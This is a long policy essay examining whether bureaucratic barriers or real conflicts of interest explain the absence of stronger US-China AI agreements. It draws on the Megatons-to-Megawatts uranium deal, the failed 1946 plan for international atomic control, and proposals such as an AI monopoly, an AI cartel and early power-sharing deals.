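The last shipment arrived in December 2013. Russia had diluted all 500 tonnes, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and received about $17 billion. The fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity while the programme ran, but it also contributed to the decline of the American uranium industry. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States still relied on Russia for about a quarter of its enrichment.

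### How much did Neff's idea matter?

Neff was an outsider in that he held no government post. But he had written a book on the international uranium market and advised the State Department, the arms control agency and the White House science office, according to Columbia University's *Thomas L. Neff*. He also had access to Mikhailov through contacts that American and Soviet scientists had built over years.

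Neff's knowledge of both weapons and trade probably helped him see that the uranium the Soviet Union could not afford to guard was a product American companies already bought. Someone who worked only on weapons might have seen it as a hazard, and someone who worked only on trade might have seen it as unfair competition.

Companies looking for cheap fuel probably would not have come up with the deal on their own. To meet commercial standards, Russia had to dilute the warhead uranium with other uranium enriched for the purpose. Making that material took about 4 million units of enrichment work a year, while the finished fuel contained only 5.5 million. Timbie concludes that the process made economic sense only as a way to get rid of weapons uranium.

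However, Neff was not the first to have the idea. Tuhus-Dubrow reports that in 1966 an official in President Johnson's administration proposed using weapons uranium for peaceful purposes. According to a note in Timbie's history, Representative Jim Leach introduced a version of the plan in Congress on 2 October 1991, three weeks before Neff's article appeared. If Neff had done nothing, someone else might have promoted the idea, though perhaps more slowly and with less knowledge of the market.

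The plan had also become feasible only shortly before Neff proposed it. Hughes (2025), in *Megatons Into Megawatts*, says it would have seemed impossible a decade earlier. By late 1991 Moscow was bankrupt and Washington feared that weapons uranium would go missing, so both had strong reasons to accept. Neff showed the two governments an agreement that these circumstances had already made possible.

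The failure of imagination may have lasted only weeks or months. Officials had the proposal from October 1991, so bureaucratic routine mainly caused the delay until the following summer. Neff said the government had many creative people, and blamed the rigid process by which departments reached decisions.

This is also a single case, and people remember it because it worked. Outsiders must have proposed many other unusual deals that went nowhere, and some of those would have been bad. The uranium purchase shows that officials can worry about a danger without considering a feasible way to reduce it, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

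### Borrowed models for AI

People designing an agreement on AI often start from a body that already exists. *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new institutions into seven models:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- responding to emergencies
- doing joint research
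- distributing benefits or access

The review covers 35 past or existing institutions that people commonly cite as examples of these models. It adds 24 rarely mentioned ones, such as the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee, which both gives scientific advice and helps manage risks.

An existing body offers ready-made tasks and rules, but copying them can leave out whatever made the body work. In 2018 France and Canada planned an AI panel modelled on the UN's climate panel. One critic cited in the review points out that the climate panel followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments. AI had no similar groundwork, and someone who looked only at the climate panel's design would not see that it was missing.

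Nuclear institutions are especially popular models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most also stress its limits as a model. AI software is harder to track than uranium, companies do most of the development, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

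Like Norland's arms control bureau, a negotiator who takes the atomic energy agency as a model will think first of inspections. She is less likely to ask what each side has that the other would pay for. The uranium purchase suggests that question, but Hatz's account of the nuclear lessons scholars have drawn does not mention the purchase. The account concentrates on treaties, regulators and the failed plan for international control in the 1940s.

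But analogies can make people more imaginative. Hatz argues that the early nuclear proposals have made equally bold ideas for AI easier to discuss, because serious people once supported those proposals. Both reviews are limited as evidence that familiar models crowd out better ones, since Hatz selected works because they used nuclear history and the review of AI institutions deliberately concentrated on proposals with precedents. A direct test would be to ask two groups of officials to list possible agreements on AI, after only one group had read about the atomic energy agency. If that group produced a narrower list, the model would be at least part of the cause.

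### An international monopoly on advanced AI

Under an international monopoly, only one jointly controlled organisation could develop the most advanced AI. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that governments should reconsider this option, since many scholars and policymakers preferred it for nuclear technology in the 1940s. States discussed it then but never adopted it, so it would still be a new arrangement.

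They argue that a monopoly would require less invasive monitoring than verifying restrictions on AI would. This is probably because inspectors would only need to find out whether a country had an advanced project. If countries kept their own projects under agreed limits, inspectors would have to look inside each one to check that it followed the rules.

Countries that joined the organisation would lose a large amount of national control. Each would have to close its most advanced projects or hand them over, including those owned by companies. Members would also have to agree on who runs the organisation, who may use its models, and what to do if the host country seizes its data centres.

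The leading state would give up the most, so it would join only if it feared a race more than it valued its lead. Trump's reluctance to "integrate" with China on AI suggests that his government does not fear a race that much. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They think it is too soon to say whether a monopoly would be more feasible than verified limits or an agreement to stop advanced AI from spreading.

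### An AI cartel

In the Perry World House collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say they think ordinary arms control will not work for AI because its civilian and military uses look so alike. Inspectors who examined a country's AI models could learn military and commercial secrets, whereas a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a different kind of agreement, in which a small group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would agree to keep military AI recognisable as military.

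They compare this with long-range missiles and space rockets, which the United States and the Soviet Union deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s both countries had put missiles in underground silos so that they could survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. This made missiles and space rockets easy to tell apart, although that was not the purpose.

The cartel would deliberately create such differences. It might require military AI to carry a digital mark, run on separate hardware, or make decisions in ways people can follow. Members would supply military AI only to countries that accepted the same standards, much as nuclear exporters require buyers to accept safeguards.

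Companies might join for commercial reasons. Vaynman and Volpe point to the American chemical industry, which took part in the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost firms $600 million a year. Governments could likewise buy AI only from firms that followed the cartel's rules.

To form a cartel, states would have to give up the chance to disguise military AI as civilian, and work with a rival to impose rules on everyone else. Vaynman and Volpe say this is possible only if being first to AGI does not let a state eliminate its adversaries, disguise brings little lasting advantage, and the rules do not expose companies' secrets. The cartel would therefore be least likely to work if the first state to reach AGI could eliminate its adversaries, which is what people who expect a decisive race fear most.

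There is also some tension within the proposal. The cartel might audit military AI regularly and monitor the places where members develop it, which sounds much like the inspections that Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse. Marks and separate hardware might reveal less, but Vaynman and Volpe leave the detailed rules for a later study. Even a successful cartel would only make military AI easier to recognise, not less dangerous, unless members used that knowledge to agree on limits.

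### Sharing power before anyone knows who will lead

In a third design, described in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the United States and China agree to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage. Like insurance, the agreement works only if it is made before the outcome is known.

In the article's example, each power has 10 units of resources and an even chance of winning. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each power is assumed to value resources by order of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. An even chance of 1 or 10,000 units is then worth the same as a certain 100, so both powers would much prefer an equal split, which would give them 5,000 each.

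Both sides would still accept an equal split if one had a 90 per cent chance of winning, but not if that chance were above about 92 per cent. The gains from a deal also tend to shrink as it becomes clearer who will win, so Forethought favours making one early.

These results depend heavily on how much the powers dislike risk. A government that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units, so it would have no reason to accept 5,000 instead. A government that mainly wanted to beat its rival might also refuse the 5,000.

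The deal would require the eventual winner to hand over half its gains when it could keep them all, which is an extreme commitment problem. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step, so that neither got far enough ahead to break the deal safely. They could also build AI systems that would enforce the terms even against their owners, or set up a joint force to enforce them. A time limit would make the commitment smaller, but each side might then race to be stronger by the time they renegotiated.

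Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. It also warns that decision-makers might find the most promising mechanisms "too strange, unfamiliar, or untested". A leader who examined the deal and refused it for that reason would not have failed to imagine it, and might well be wise to refuse, since nobody has shown that an AI system would reliably enforce a treaty against the state that built it.

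### Aren't there already plenty of proposals?

A lack of imagination may not be what is holding governments back. A single review contains 49 proposals, and anyone in a foreign ministry can read about an international monopoly or an AI cartel. If officials are not pursuing these ideas, perhaps they don't like them.

But scholars can publish a proposal without any government considering it. Neff's article set out an exchange that the United States and Russia might both want. Before the United States could offer it, officials had to decide how much uranium to buy, which agency would buy it, and what would happen to American enrichment plants. They also had to find a way around the country's trade laws. Even a president who liked the idea could not approve a deal until somebody did this work.

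The three AI designs are no further along than Neff's idea was when he published it. Nobody has settled who would run the monopoly, what marks the cartel would require, or how the powers would enforce an early deal. We therefore don't know whether the designs are feasible, and we can't yet call it a failure of imagination if governments have left them out.

The number of proposals also makes the choice look wider than it is. Several of the 49 are modelled on the same climate panel, so a minister could read six of them and still have only one kind of agreement to consider.

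Officials can't study all 49 properly, either. They can reasonably drop most of them after a quick look, provided they judge each one by what it might achieve and not by how much it resembles existing agreements.

Governments rarely publish the papers in which officials set out options for ministers, so outsiders usually can't tell which proposals officials have drafted and assessed. If such a paper on AI came to light and listed only an incident channel, a statement of principles and an inspection treaty, it would suggest a narrow search, but officials might have discussed other ideas elsewhere or left them out for good reasons. Showing a failure of imagination would also require evidence that they had overlooked a particular agreement that would have worked for both governments. Nobody has yet published such evidence for AI.

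## The plan for international control of atomic energy, 1944 to 1946

Governments do sometimes pursue arrangements that nobody has tried. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if an international authority took control of all dangerous atomic activity worldwide. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the episode for lessons about later technologies such as AI. The episode shows signs of all three barriers, but it is doubtful that any of them caused the plan to fail.

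### From Bohr's warning to a detailed plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Roosevelt that August, while American scientists were still building the bomb in secret. He expected an arms race after the war, and urged both leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on controlling it. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, Bohr asked for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how control would work. The meeting with Roosevelt mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk, though Bohr thought it had gone well. Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

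In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, proposed introducing international control in three stages. Countries would first share basic research and then admit UN inspectors. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, so the United States needed a proposal to put to it. Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the job to a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, which recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of a government power agency, led them, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the drafting. They worked on the proposal almost full time for more than seven weeks, according to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

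The consultants rejected the obvious design, which was to let countries develop atomic energy but send inspectors to check that they were not making bombs. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, explains why. Most of the steps in making reactor fuel are also steps in making a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners intended. The design would require a great many inspectors, all expert enough to keep up with new discoveries, and good scientists would not want to work as policemen. As long as countries ran dangerous plants, they would also suspect one another of cheating, which would tempt them to cheat first.

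The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from countries. A new Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, refine the ore, run the reactors that made plutonium and do all research on atomic explosives. Any country running its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, so nobody would have to establish what it wanted the uranium for. Countries could still run research reactors and power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or mixed with a substance meant to make it useless for bombs. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country would gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory if the system collapsed.

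States had never accepted anything like this. The duties in the UN Charter, then less than a year old, were less binding and less intrusive, and nobody was proposing such controls for any other weapon. Wu describes the effort as diplomats' first attempt to set up a worldwide system for controlling and using a scientific discovery.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on a say in the policy. He set out his own version at the UN on 14 June, in a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy.

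| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority has "dominion" over the ores, but private companies may mine them | No international ownership |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end of the transition | The United States gives them up once controls and penalties are working | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
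| Violations | An illegal mine or plant warns other countries in time to act | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no country can veto | Countries pass laws to punish violators, and the veto stays |

Baruch's team consisted mostly of bankers, along with a mining engineer who doubted that any international body could manage all the mines. Mining executives also lobbied Baruch against international ownership. Baruch insisted on punishment partly because he thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within a year. He had wanted to negotiate the abolition of all weapons, but Byrnes restricted him to atomic energy. Wu suggests that he may also have insisted on punishment to make the one agreement he could negotiate as secure as possible.

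The Soviet plan was less one-sided than it may look in the table. Zaidi and Dafoe say it left penalties to each country's own laws. But according to a July 1946 press report, Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, Gromyko called this a misinterpretation and said the Security Council could impose sanctions. The Soviet Union had a veto there, however, so it could have blocked any sanctions against itself.

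In October a technical committee of the UN commission reported that it had found no scientific reason to think control would be unworkable. The Soviet member called this conclusion hypothetical, because the information was incomplete and most of it had come from the Americans. Later that month the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

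Soviet officials were less united in private. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, draws on cables from Stalin's archive. A scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, complained on 12 October that the Soviet Union was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved Molotov's request to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

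This did not produce an agreement. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss's dispatch for the *New York Herald Tribune* (1946). (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council.) The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the talks continued without result until November 1949.

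### A radical design becomes official policy

The consultants produced a radical and detailed design in under two months, and the United States proposed a version of it to the UN three months later. This history is evidence against the view that governments fail to reach agreements because they cannot think of unfamiliar ones.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the idea got so far. Officials and the public feared atomic war. They had just lived through a war that made ordinary politics look inadequate, and governments were already founding new institutions such as the UN. Atomic scientists, who had enormous prestige, campaigned for international control. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also started from a promise the United States had already made to seek control, so the consultants could spend their time on how to achieve it.

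The American planners may still have shown a narrower failure of imagination. Wu found that they said very little about what Moscow would accept. Acheson did warn a member of Baruch's team that the Russians would not tolerate a system that relied mainly on inspection. But the planners mostly focused on preventing Soviet cheating and seldom asked what would make the Soviet Union want to sign.

Wu mentions one deal they might have considered. In a 1970 history of the negotiations, Joseph Lieberman suggested that Moscow might have accepted foreign inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu says nobody could prove or disprove this. American officials had also thought of linking atomic energy to Eastern Europe. In June 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, suggested trading atomic information for a settlement there, though he expected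 the Soviet Union to make the concessions in the region. American leaders might well have rejected Lieberman's deal however long they thought about it, because it meant abandoning several countries to Stalin.

### Muddle and secrecy

Norland's package failed because each department followed its procedures, but American atomic policy in 1945 suffered more from a lack of procedures. In November Bush complained to Stimson that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". Congressional committees, diplomats, generals and scientific advisers all had influence at various times, and nobody was clearly in charge. Zaidi and Dafoe call this "muddling through", and it looks more like Allison's model of officials bargaining than his model of organisations following fixed routines.

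Many of those involved had short-term aims. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic diplomacy. Stimson made his main appeal for international control just before he retired, when it could add to his legacy at little risk to himself. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and soon regretted it. Not all of these motives worked against control, since Byrnes's rivalry with Congress helped to produce the plan. But Truman's search for votes led him to give the plan to Baruch, who made it harder for Moscow to accept.

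Domestic politics also hindered the plan. Congress was debating whether the military or civilians should run the American atomic programme, and scientists who might have improved the international plan spent much of their time lobbying on that question instead. The debate also made international control more partisan, because Republicans who sided with the military on domestic control tended to side with it on international control too. Politicians got little guidance from public opinion. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have it.

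Secrecy probably did the most damage to the quality of decisions. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Bush and the chemist James Conant thought it would take three or four, and they were right. But Groves controlled the information and used secrecy rules to stifle the argument. He was confident partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he could not mention and others therefore could not question. Baruch's team got no better guidance from Byrnes, who told them that Conant had learned nothing about Soviet atomic work on a visit to Russia, so the assumption was that the Russians knew nothing.

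American officials also knew little about their own country's atomic arsenal. In January 1946 military planners assumed they would have 196 atomic bombs for a war with the Soviet Union, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

The scientists also made mistakes. The plan could safely leave power stations under national control only if denaturing worked, and the consultants admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse it. Soon after the report came out, Groves convened leading bomb scientists to review denaturing, according to the Department of State press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Baruch told the UN that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing, and 25 years later Wu noted that nobody had shown it to work.

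### How distrust grew

The two allies were already quarrelling over Poland, Romania and Germany in 1945. While the consultants were writing their report, newspapers revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the diplomat George Kennan argued in a long telegram to Washington that Soviet policy was expansionist by nature. Soviet troops missed a deadline for leaving Iran, and Churchill warned of an "iron curtain" across Europe. By the middle of 1946 Truman no longer believed that concessions could moderate Soviet policy, so Baruch was presenting an offer that his own government had largely lost faith in.

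Some of the plan's supporters had never had much faith in it. Zaidi and Dafoe describe "realists" who saw international politics as a contest for power but backed control because it was popular with voters and because they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Others liked Baruch's version because it involved so little risk for the United States. Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to a weaker one, since they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades without an agreement. These supporters could help make the plan official policy, but they were unlikely to make concessions to save it.

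The Soviet side was no more sincere. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. He saw the talks as a chance to embarrass the United States and to extract knowledge of its programme through "scientific exchange".

Each side had good evidence for its distrust of the other, so that distrust was not an institutional barrier. Soviet agents such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on secrets from the American bomb project. The Soviet government had reason to fear that inspectors would find its atomic plants and that American bombers would then attack them, since several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

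The clearer American mistake was to underestimate Soviet ability. According to a wartime joke in Washington, the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Someone who thought Soviet technology was that backward, and expected the American monopoly to last 20 years, would see little reason to trade it for a treaty. A more accurate view of Soviet science would have made international control look more attractive, even to an American who trusted Stalin no more than before.

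### Would the plan have succeeded without the barriers?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. If so, removing one cause would have made little difference. As an invented example, suppose three independent obstacles each had an 80 per cent chance of blocking agreement. The chance of getting past all three would be 0.8 per cent, and removing one would raise it to only 4 per cent. The real obstacles were not independent, so the calculation is only an illustration.

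If the planners had thought more imaginatively about what Moscow wanted, they might have found a better opening offer. But they would have needed something Stalin valued more than a bomb, and nobody has shown that the United States had such a thing to give.

With better organisation, Truman might have sent the consultants' plan to the UN unchanged. This would have avoided the quarrel over the veto, which took up much of the talks. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not it cast a veto. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the control body might take some decisions by majority vote, and the Americans missed a chance to explore the idea. Wu, following an earlier historian, blames Baruch's stubbornness, but Baruch had resigned by then.

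However, the Soviet Union also objected to features that Baruch had taken from the consultants' plan. Gromyko called international ownership, the centre of their design, "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs for most of the transition. The consultants also had not said when it would have to stop.

**Rivalry.** Even if officials had assumed less about each other, they would still have had to decide which side would take the first risk. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that Moscow had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies. Baruch's plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have revealed its supplies while the United States still had its bombs and could walk away. The Soviet plan put the first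 risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building some. This is the kind of commitment problem Fearon describes, and it would have existed even between two well-run governments with no prejudices.

Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine an inspection scheme that would have given the Americans enough information to feel safe without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its existence. Soviet leaders wanted to hide how weak the war had left their country, and Skobel'tsyn expected any international authority to be American in practice.

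The United States also had reasons to keep the bomb. It had discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946, while the Soviet Union kept a large army near Western Europe. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department, wrote that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". A history published by the US Department of Energy says that Washington would not give up its deterrent without adequate controls.

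Perhaps neither government wanted a deal the other could accept. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. This is one man's recollection, but it fits Stalin's crash programme. Holloway warns that the cables show only that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, not that they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

Zaidi and Dafoe think control could have succeeded only if history had been very different. For example, Stalin might have died in 1945 and left more accommodating successors, the United States and the Soviet Union might have been equally strong in both atomic and conventional forces, or leaders might have worried far more about an arms race. This last condition is partly connected to the barriers, because Groves's bad estimates made American leaders worry less than they should have. But better estimates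 in Washington would not have changed Stalin's mind, and he does not seem to have feared either the bomb or an arms race.

### One case, and a different technology

This is a single case, and one large shock could have changed the result. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise readers to learn from how officials formed their beliefs and plans rather than rely mainly on the outcome. The confusion on the American side is well documented, but historians know much less about the Soviet side, where there may have been similar confusion that left less evidence.

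Several of the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe list would make AI harder to control. Two of them, private development and harder verification, also appear in Hatz's review of nuclear analogies. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI is already valuable throughout the economy, that the field is easier to enter, and that the risk of accidents is harder to understand and manage.

Nuclear weapons and AI may also differ in strategic value. Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, more warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

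Other differences could make agreement easier now. In 1946 the great powers knew less about each other than they do today, and Zaidi and Dafoe, writing in 2021, thought the powers' interests had also been more directly opposed. But by 1946 everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and the war had made people willing to try new institutions. AI may not cause a visible disaster before governments have to negotiate.

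## Telling a barrier from a real conflict of interest

Historians of the atomic talks can read Stalin's cables and American memoranda but still cannot be sure what either government would have signed. The equivalent files on AI are closed, so anyone who blames institutions for the lack of a stronger agreement between the United States and China has to argue from public statements and the two governments' actions.

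### The argument and the evidence it needs

The institutional explanation makes three claims and draws a conclusion from them:

- There is an agreement that both governments would prefer to having none.
- They have not adopted it.
- Private information, commitment problems and verification problems do not account for this.
- Therefore something inside one or both governments does.

A researcher who claims that both governments would prefer an agreement has to say which agreement, because "cooperation on AI" is too vague for anyone to prefer or reject. She should also write down the terms before she studies why the talks failed. Otherwise, she could use hindsight to invent a deal that the leaders would seem to have liked.

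A government's public support for an agreement is weak evidence that it wants one. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter then worked with the agency to carry it out, according to *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024). Attending talks is also weak evidence. Former American officials see AI talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Even a government that wants no limits would have that reason to attend. A government reveals more about what it wants when it makes a sacrifice, for example by overruling a company that objects or by letting inspectors into similar facilities.

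A delay of a few months can easily look like a failure to agree, so timing matters when establishing that governments have not adopted an agreement. On 25 September 2026, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that Trump and Xi had ended their Washington summit without a formal agreement on AI. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel. These may or may not count as a formal agreement.

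A researcher who has shown that both governments would prefer an agreement has already allowed for cheating, so commitment and verification problems can't explain why there isn't one. Haggling is harder to rule out. The package of a joint laboratory and a computing quota would leave Norland 15 better off than no agreement and Sudland 10 better off. Sudland might refuse it for a year in the hope of getting some of Norland's 15, even if nothing is wrong inside either government. The researcher could check the record of counter-offers. If Sudland kept asking for a larger quota, it was haggling, but if it never replied, the refusal had some other cause.

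Even then, the conclusion follows only if nothing else could have blocked the agreement. An ally may have objected, an election may have interrupted the talks, or enough senators may have opposed the terms on their merits. So a researcher who has ruled out Fearon's explanations still needs positive evidence of a barrier, such as a memo that never left the department that received it.

### The structural explanation

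The main rival explanation is that no stronger agreement would suit both the United States and China. Chatham House, a London think tank, made this case in March 2026. It sees no incentive for the United States to constrain its many large AI companies through international agreements when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its training methods. International bodies cannot force either country to do anything. Companies also have far more money than the agencies that might regulate them. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which Chatham House calls less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

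Roberts and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. States see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, and no world government exists to enforce their promises, so they are especially wary of one another about AI. International bodies could reduce this wariness, but they have multiplied, their responsibilities overlap, and they have been slow to adapt to a world with more states and more complicated problems. Roberts and colleagues call the obstacles significant but not insurmountable. They see some room for agreement because a deal between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to manage the main risks.

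American officials have since strengthened the structural case. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the Washington summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Trump resisted curbs when Xi urged safeguards at that summit. Both presidents took much the same positions again in November, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). Xi has raised the subject with Trump in person more than once, so Trump's officials have not hidden it from him.

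Chatham House and Roberts et al. mostly use "institutions" to mean international bodies. An institutional barrier, as defined here, lies in how governments handle proposals, so only some of the obstacles these sources describe qualify.

| Obstacle | Source | Is it an institutional barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington would rather help its AI companies than bind them | Chatham House | No, if this is considered policy |
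| Beijing will not let outsiders see model weights | Chatham House | No, for agreements that need such access |
| International bodies cannot enforce rules | Chatham House | No, this is a commitment problem |
| International bodies overlap and adapt slowly | Roberts and colleagues | Only if governments send proposals to an unsuitable body out of habit |
| Companies resist costly rules | Chatham House | No, if officials weigh their objections and agree |
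| Regulators lack the staff and computing power to assess models | Chatham House | Yes, if this makes a government misjudge a proposal |
| Diplomats remain largely unaware of what AI implies | Chatham House | Yes |
| Talk of an arms race undermines trust | Roberts and colleagues | Yes, if officials believe it without checking |

Chatham House mentions the diplomats in a single sentence, without evidence, but this obstacle could matter a great deal. A foreign ministry that does not understand AI cannot tell whether an agreement is feasible. It might also accept the structural explanation too readily, because it would not know which forms of verification reveal a model's weights.

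Washington does have some incentive to make an agreement. American law does not bind developers in China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November about "dangerous" Chinese models that he said were being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. A government with that worry has a reason to seek commitments from Beijing and might have to offer something in return. Bessent's own answer was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He may have considered a trade and decided against it, or nobody may have suggested one.

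China's position on model weights likewise rules out only some agreements. It does not rule out limits that inspectors could check by counting chips or that could be checked with satellite images of data centres. Sudland refused an inspection treaty but would have accepted a different package, so we need to know what else anyone has offered China.

Chatham House also wrote that competition had halted discussions on global AI governance. Two months later, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Their governments have not accepted anything enforceable, so Chatham House's main point still holds, but the obstacle to talking about AI was evidently not very hard to remove.

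Both explanations fit what has happened so far, which makes them hard to tell apart. The incident channel requires little of either country, as the structural explanation predicts, and it copies an arrangement that rivals have used since 1963, as the institutional explanation predicts. A proposed agreement that also required little but had no close precedent would be a better test, because leaders should accept it if only interests matter, but officials might neglect it if routine matters too.

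The US and China may soon provide a case of this sort. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rival governments have little experience with such exchanges. If the exchange stalls because no office has the authority to approve sharing a testing method, that would be evidence of a barrier. If officials approve the methods and a minister then decides that they reveal too much, that would be evidence of a conflict of interest.

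### Four tests

Researchers have several ways to separate the two explanations, each with an established method behind it.

| Test | Method | Suggests a barrier | Suggests a conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find where a proposal stopped | Process tracing, which reconstructs each step from documents and interviews | It stopped before anyone with authority had examined it | A leader examined it and said no |
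| Look at issues on which the same rivals agreed | Structured comparison of cases | They accepted equally costly terms in a more familiar form | They accepted only terms that cost them less |
| See whether a leader can unblock it | Before-and-after comparison | It moves although the terms have not changed | It moves only when the terms improve, or not at all |
| Put another author's name on the same terms | Randomised experiment | Officials who have studied the terms still rate them lower under the rival's name | The name makes no difference |

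Political scientists who use process tracing distinguish hoop tests from smoking-gun tests. An explanation that fails a hoop test must be rejected, but passing doesn't prove it. For example, a barrier can't have blocked an agreement unless a workable text existed. An explanation passes a smoking-gun test if researchers find evidence that is rare but strongly supports it, such as a minister's diary entry saying she first heard of the proposal from a newspaper. Not finding such evidence weakens the explanation only slightly.

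The tests also detect different barriers. A leader's order can move a proposal stuck between departments, but it will not help if the leader shares the assumption that the rival always cheats, or if nobody has thought of the option. Changing the author's name on a proposal reveals bias against a rival but not a slow clearance process. One test could therefore find no barrier even though a different barrier is holding the proposal back.

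A single result is unlikely to settle whether a barrier blocked an agreement. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a one in four chance that one did. A result that is twice as likely if there was a barrier as if there was not should raise her estimate to 40 per cent. Four such results should raise it to 84 per cent if they are independent, but much less if they all come from interviews with the same disappointed negotiator.

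Neither Chatham House nor Roberts and colleagues apply tests of this kind, and no published study appears to have applied them systematically to AI. The following first attempt relies on public evidence about the United States and China.

### The US-China talks from 2024 to 2026

In November 2023 Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of AI. The table lists the main meetings since then.

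| Meeting | Who led | Result on AI | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department; Yang Tao of China's Foreign Ministry | An exchange of views | Any next step |
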